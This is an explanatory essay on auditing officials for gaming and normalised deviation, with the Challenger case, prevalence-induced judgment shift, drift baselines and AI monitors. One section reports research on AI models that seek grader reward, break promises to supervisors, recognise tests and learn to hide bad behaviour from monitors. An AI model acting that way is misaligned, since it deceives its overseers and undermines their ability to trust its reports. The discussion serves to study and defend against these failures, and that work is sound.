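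Managers should also avoid tying pay to the audit's score. The loan officers had a direct financial reason to get applications over the cut-off, and a bonus for having few flags would give benefits officers a similar reason to avoid being flagged. But removing the financial incentive isn't enough, as the tennis umpires changed their calls even though their formal assessments were unaffected. Organisations face the same temptation when they report their own scores, as the veterans' board did with its accuracy figure.

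Keeping the standard secret is unfair to officials, who can't follow a standard nobody has told them about or challenge a flag without knowing what it measures. Secrecy is also a weaker defence than it seems. The loan officers didn't need to know the rating formula, because they could change the figures until the application passed.

Publishing every detail of the audit also makes it easier to evade. If an officer knows that the control chart flags monthly approval rates above 50.4 percent, she can keep hers at 50 percent. A CUSUM would usually flag her within three months, but a determined officer could learn to avoid that too.

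A reasonable compromise is for the agency to tell officers what counts as a good decision, which data the software uses, that it logs their edits, and what happens after a flag. Officers need to know the standard to do their jobs, but they don't need to know which of their files reviewers will check next, so the agency can keep that secret. A flagged officer should also be able to see the figures behind the flag, even if they reveal something about the threshold.

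### AI models that learn what the grader rewards

AI agents can adapt to monitoring too, through their training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program or another model, scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, rather than learning to do the task well as the developer hopes. Researchers call this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards good work, a reward-seeking model looks the same as one that has learned to do the task well.

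Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked as follows:

1. Make two copies of the same model.
2. Train one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which state that the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another.
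3. Train the other copy on documents that state the reverse.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses the first way of writing code.

*grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it*

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference when it conflicts with someone else's. The documents have to include this conflict because a model given only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too. As a check, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party (users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time.

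They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. The clearest example, in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, concerns honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task:

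| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, and the late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. In a separate test of one coding habit, the gap was 33 points for an open model and 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward.

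These were unfinished models, and the tests mostly involved programming, so the figures don't show how a released agent would decide benefit claims. But they do cast doubt on whether an agent treats a test case like a real one, as anchor cases assume. Højmark and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. Telling an agent that nobody is checking is therefore a poor way to find out how it behaves unobserved.

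An agency can reduce the problem by putting anchor cases into the agent's normal queue, in the same format as real claims, and by having people review a random sample of the real claims. It should also ask the supplier to keep some checks out of training. Training an agent against its monitor can make the monitor unreliable, because the training rewards the agent for avoiding flags, whether it gives up the bad behaviour or only learns when and how to hide it.

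## When the deviation has become normal practice

People who game an audit usually know they are departing from the standard, but an office can also do so in good faith when a shortcut becomes so common that staff and monitors treat it as normal. The idea of normalised deviation comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), which explains why NASA kept launching space shuttles with seals it knew were faulty.

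### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, and the second was a backup for the first. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either of them. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, and later investigations trace how NASA's standard moved:

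1. In 1977 a test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, when it should have closed. A NASA engineer called leaving the design as it was "unacceptable", but the contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected no serious problem and the design stayed.
2. In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight.
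3. In December 1982 NASA accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup and gave the joint a more serious risk rating. Flights continued.
4. In January 1985, after three very cold nights, gas got past a primary ring and reached the second one. Engineers concluded that the erosion was within their experience and that such cold was unlikely to return.
5. A year later, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and Challenger took off at 36°F.

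After each flight, engineers made the damage they had just accepted part of the standard for the next one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares this growing body of accepted experience to "an elastic waistband". Engineers came to treat erosion, once a warning, as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission, gave an example in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. When officials cleared Challenger to fly, they noted that the 1985 erosion had reached only a third of a ring's radius, while a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman argued that a new bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, because the beam should not have cracked.

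The archives showed that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures, Vaughan told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had expected to find managers who had broken the rules. Her *System Effects* explains why the warnings seemed harmless. Flights with little or no damage followed flights with erosion, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. The worst incidents looked like freak events, and the milder ones became so frequent that they seemed routine.

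The Presidential Commission put more weight on missing information. In *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, it concluded that the people who decided to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings. Vaughan argues that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion but had come to define it as an acceptable risk. The difference matters for an audit because better reporting won't help if the reports describe the problem as normal.

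Later events support Vaughan's explanation. After Challenger, NASA began recording all anomalies to track them over time, but it still lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after insulating foam damaged the wing. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had come to classify such damage as "in-family", meaning within past experience. The Columbia board endorsed Vaughan's explanation, but this isn't independent support, because Vaughan wrote that chapter of its report. Two disasters also can't show how often normalised deviations end in harm.

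### A baseline that moves with the officer

A drift audit can repeat NASA's mistake if it compares each month with the recent past. Suppose an officer decides 200 cases a month, and her approval rate starts at 40 percent and rises by half a percentage point each month. The average of the previous twelve months lags her current rate by 6.5 months, so the gap between them settles at 6.5 × 0.5 = 3.25 points. One standard error is about 3.5 points, and the control chart flags a gap of three standard errors, or about 10.5 points, so the steady rise would not trigger a flag by itself.

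| Month | Approval rate | Gap from previous 12 months | Gap from the original 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46% | 3.25 points | 6 points (1.7 standard errors) |
| 21 | 50.5% | 3.25 points | 10.5 points (3.0) |
| 36 | 58% | 3.25 points | 18 points (5.2) |

Her rate rises by 18 points over three years, but the expected gap between it and the moving average never comes near the limit. In any one month, she has only about a 2 percent chance of crossing the limit through random variation. If her rate is compared with the original 40 percent instead, the expected gap passes three standard errors in month 21.

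A CUSUM would flag her after about a year and a half against the moving average, and after about a year against the fixed 40 percent. But if her rate rose by only a quarter of a point a month, the gap from the moving average would be just under half a standard error. The CUSUM's allowance would cancel that gap, so the running total would not tend to grow however high her rate climbed.

NASA's system for tracking anomalies had a similar flaw. According to Vaughan, it picked up only anomalies "outside the data base" of earlier ones, so each accepted case of erosion made it less likely to pick up the next.

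### Colleagues who drift together

Suppose the approval rates of all 20 officers in an office drift from 40 to 58 percent over the same three years, so comparing each officer with colleagues shows no gap. A new officer joins who applies the rule as written and approves 40 percent. The chart's lower limit for the office is now about 47.5 percent, so she has a 98 percent chance of being flagged in her first month. Her supervisor may respond by training her to make the same mistake as the rest of the office.

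A senior reviewer may not notice the deviation, especially one who learned the job in the same office. NASA's flight reviews had four levels and encouraged open argument, but the people at the higher levels relied on analysis from the engineers closest to the boosters, who had already judged the erosion acceptable. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", meaning that an organisation's structure hides how serious a problem is, even when nobody is concealing anything.

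### A looser definition of error

An agency can also eliminate deviations on paper by changing what counts as an error. Feynman found an example in the shuttle's main engines, whose turbine blades sometimes cracked. The US aviation regulator counted a crack as a failure. NASA came to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might always grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them in time, but he doubted that anyone knew this.

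The same thing can happen with benefit claims. Suppose reviewers read 100 approvals and find 12 without the second medical report the rule requires, including two with no medical report at all. If the agency stops counting a missing second report as an error, its error rate falls from 12 percent to 2 percent, although the files are the same. The veterans' board kept its reported accuracy high in a similar way, by counting only "undebatable" errors.

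The definition can also change without anyone deciding to change it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the other, that share fell in stages from 50 percent to 6 percent after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgements stayed the same.

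The shift persisted when the researchers told students in advance that blue dots would become rarer, and when they cut the share of blue dots suddenly. It also persisted when they asked students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent, though the money seems to have reduced the shift.

In another experiment, which was closer to an audit, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. For some students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent, and these students began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had earlier approved. If an audit works and bad decisions become rare, reviewers may start to count smaller faults as errors, and the agency may wrongly conclude that nothing has improved.

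A deviation becomes more common as it turns into normal practice, and Levari and colleagues tested an increase as well as a decrease. When the share of blue dots rose from 6 percent to 50 percent, students called fewer of the borderline dots blue. By analogy, a reviewer who sees more and more weak approvals may stop regarding the borderline ones as weak.

Reviewers with professional training may be less prone to this. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), 25 novices and 21 medical professionals looked for abnormal blood cells, whose share fell from 50 percent to 20. When participants were told after each answer whether they were right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal as abnormal cells became rarer, but the professionals shifted less. Without this feedback, neither group's standard shifted significantly.

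Lyu and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that Levari's effect is most reliable when people get no feedback, don't know how common the target is and have no clear standard. Reviewers of borderline benefit claims often work under those conditions, so an agency can't assume that their standard is steady or predict which way it will move.

### Keeping a fixed standard

Telling reviewers to stay consistent is unlikely to be enough, since it didn't work for the students. The agency can measure the shift by having officers and reviewers decide anchor cases again, without knowing which files are anchor cases or what anyone decided before. The paired test described for AI agents then shows whether the standard has moved. The agreed answers to the anchor cases should come from the written rule or from experts outside the office, because answers chosen by the office's own staff last year may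 already contain the drift.

Outside reviewers can notice habits that insiders no longer question, but they need real independence. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority, and its outside safety panel inspected too rarely. According to the Presidential Commission's *The Silent Safety Program*, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference between NASA and Thiokol before the final launch. A benefits agency should therefore pay outside reviewers from a budget the audited office doesn't control, and let them choose which files to review. Reviewers also have to learn how the office works. Vaughan found that the Commission misunderstood NASA's decisions partly because it didn't understand the technical language.

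Each change to the rules or to the definition of an error needs a dated record of who approved it and on what evidence. The record should compare the new rule with both the original and the previous version. An agency that requires two medical reports, then one, and later only a phone call with the doctor may consider each step small. Comparing the latest rule with the original makes the total change much easier to notice.

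Finally, the audit should use two baselines, one fixed and one moving, because they detect different things:

| Against the last 12 months | Against the fixed baseline | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | A large recent change |
| No flag | Flag | Slow drift, or an old change that has settled |
| Flag | No flag | A recent return to the original standard |

An officer who had drifted to 58 percent and came back to 42 after retraining would belong in the last row. An audit with only a moving baseline would flag her improvement as drift. Adding a second baseline means more false alarms. With 1,000 steady officers, two control charts would raise up to about five a month, compared with about three for one chart.

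### Telling reform from drift

One objection to a fixed baseline is that it treats legitimate reform as drift. For example, it could have flagged Social Security Administration examiners in the 1960s for following changes in the law.

The agency should update the fixed baseline, but only when someone with the authority to change the rule does so on a recorded date. Suppose experts approve 200 of 500 anchor cases under the old rule and 230 under the new one. If the anchor cases resemble the office's ordinary claims, the reform should raise approvals from 40 to 46 percent, so the agency moves the baseline to 46 percent. If the office then approves 52 percent, the reform explains six points of the rise, and the other six need another explanation.

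Managers could abuse this by rewriting the rule to match whatever their staff already do. Changing the rule is sometimes right, because officers may have discovered that the second medical report adds nothing. But the agency should base the change on evidence about claims, such as whether the second report ever changes the outcome, not on how common the practice is. Formal approval alone is a weak safeguard, since NASA approved the growing damage to the seals in its flight reviews. If the chart keeps the original baseline next to the revised one, an outsider can at least see how far the standard has moved in total.

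A fixed baseline also becomes less accurate over time, as new kinds of claim appear that the original model never covered. After several years, a flag for departing from the baseline is a good reason to examine an office's rules and habits, but a poor one for singling out an officer.

### AI monitors that learn from dismissed alerts

An AI agent trained on the decisions of the office that drifted to 58 percent would learn the drifted standard. A monitor that keeps learning from its users can also come to treat their deviations as normal.

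*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that has this weakness and a partial defence against it. The monitor compares each user request, rather than the agent's actions, with short sentences that describe good working habits or known mistakes, such as assuming that new software works without checking the live site. Wang calls these sentences anchors, but they are descriptions of behaviour, unlike the anchor cases in a drift audit.

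*score = similarity to the three closest good examples − similarity to the three closest bad examples*

A low score, or a very close match with a single bad example, triggers an alert. The user can then label the alert as true or false, and the program uses the labels when it retrains:

- Each "false" label multiplies the weight of the bad example behind the alert by 0.7.
- Each "true" label multiplies that weight by 1.1.
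- A request that set off a false alarm becomes a new good example, and one that set off a true alarm becomes a new bad example.

Suppose a developer has got used to skipping a check and dismisses five alerts about it by labeling them "false". The weight of the relevant bad example falls to 0.7⁵, or 17 percent of its original value, and the system adds five requests to skip the check to its good examples. It takes nearly four "true" labels to restore the weight lost to one "false" label.

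As a defence, the program tests each update before accepting it. It runs the original and the retrained examples on the same 100 requests, half of them deviations, and calculates an AUC for each set. The AUC is the chance that the program rates a random deviation as more suspicious than a random acceptable request, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The program accepts the update if the AUC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if the AUC falls by more than 0.01, and marks anything in between as marginal. Compass also keeps a tamper-evident log of changes to the examples, which serves as a dated record of rule changes.

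The 100 requests serve much the same purpose as anchor cases, but they protect only against the mistakes they include. If none of them involves the check that the developer skips, the program can learn to ignore that check without lowering the AUC. Each update also has to be compared with the first version. If each were compared only with the one before, ten losses of 0.009 would lower the AUC by 0.09 without any update being rejected.

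It is too early to say how well this works in practice. The program reached an AUC of 0.92 on the 100 requests, but only after Wang added bad examples based on its errors on those same requests. Wang reports an AUC of 0.83 on requests from real sessions in the abstract, but the body of the paper lists that result as still to come. The program's users were Wang's team and a small private group, and nobody has studied it over a long period.

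An organisation that uses such a monitor could run the first version alongside the current one as a fixed baseline. Suppose that in 1,000 sessions the first version raises 60 alerts and the current version raises only 20 of them. Someone who had no part in labelling the earlier alerts should read the other 40. Many will probably be the harmless alerts that retraining was meant to remove. If most of the 40 involve the same skipped check, retraining has also stopped the monitor from flagging a bad habit among its users.
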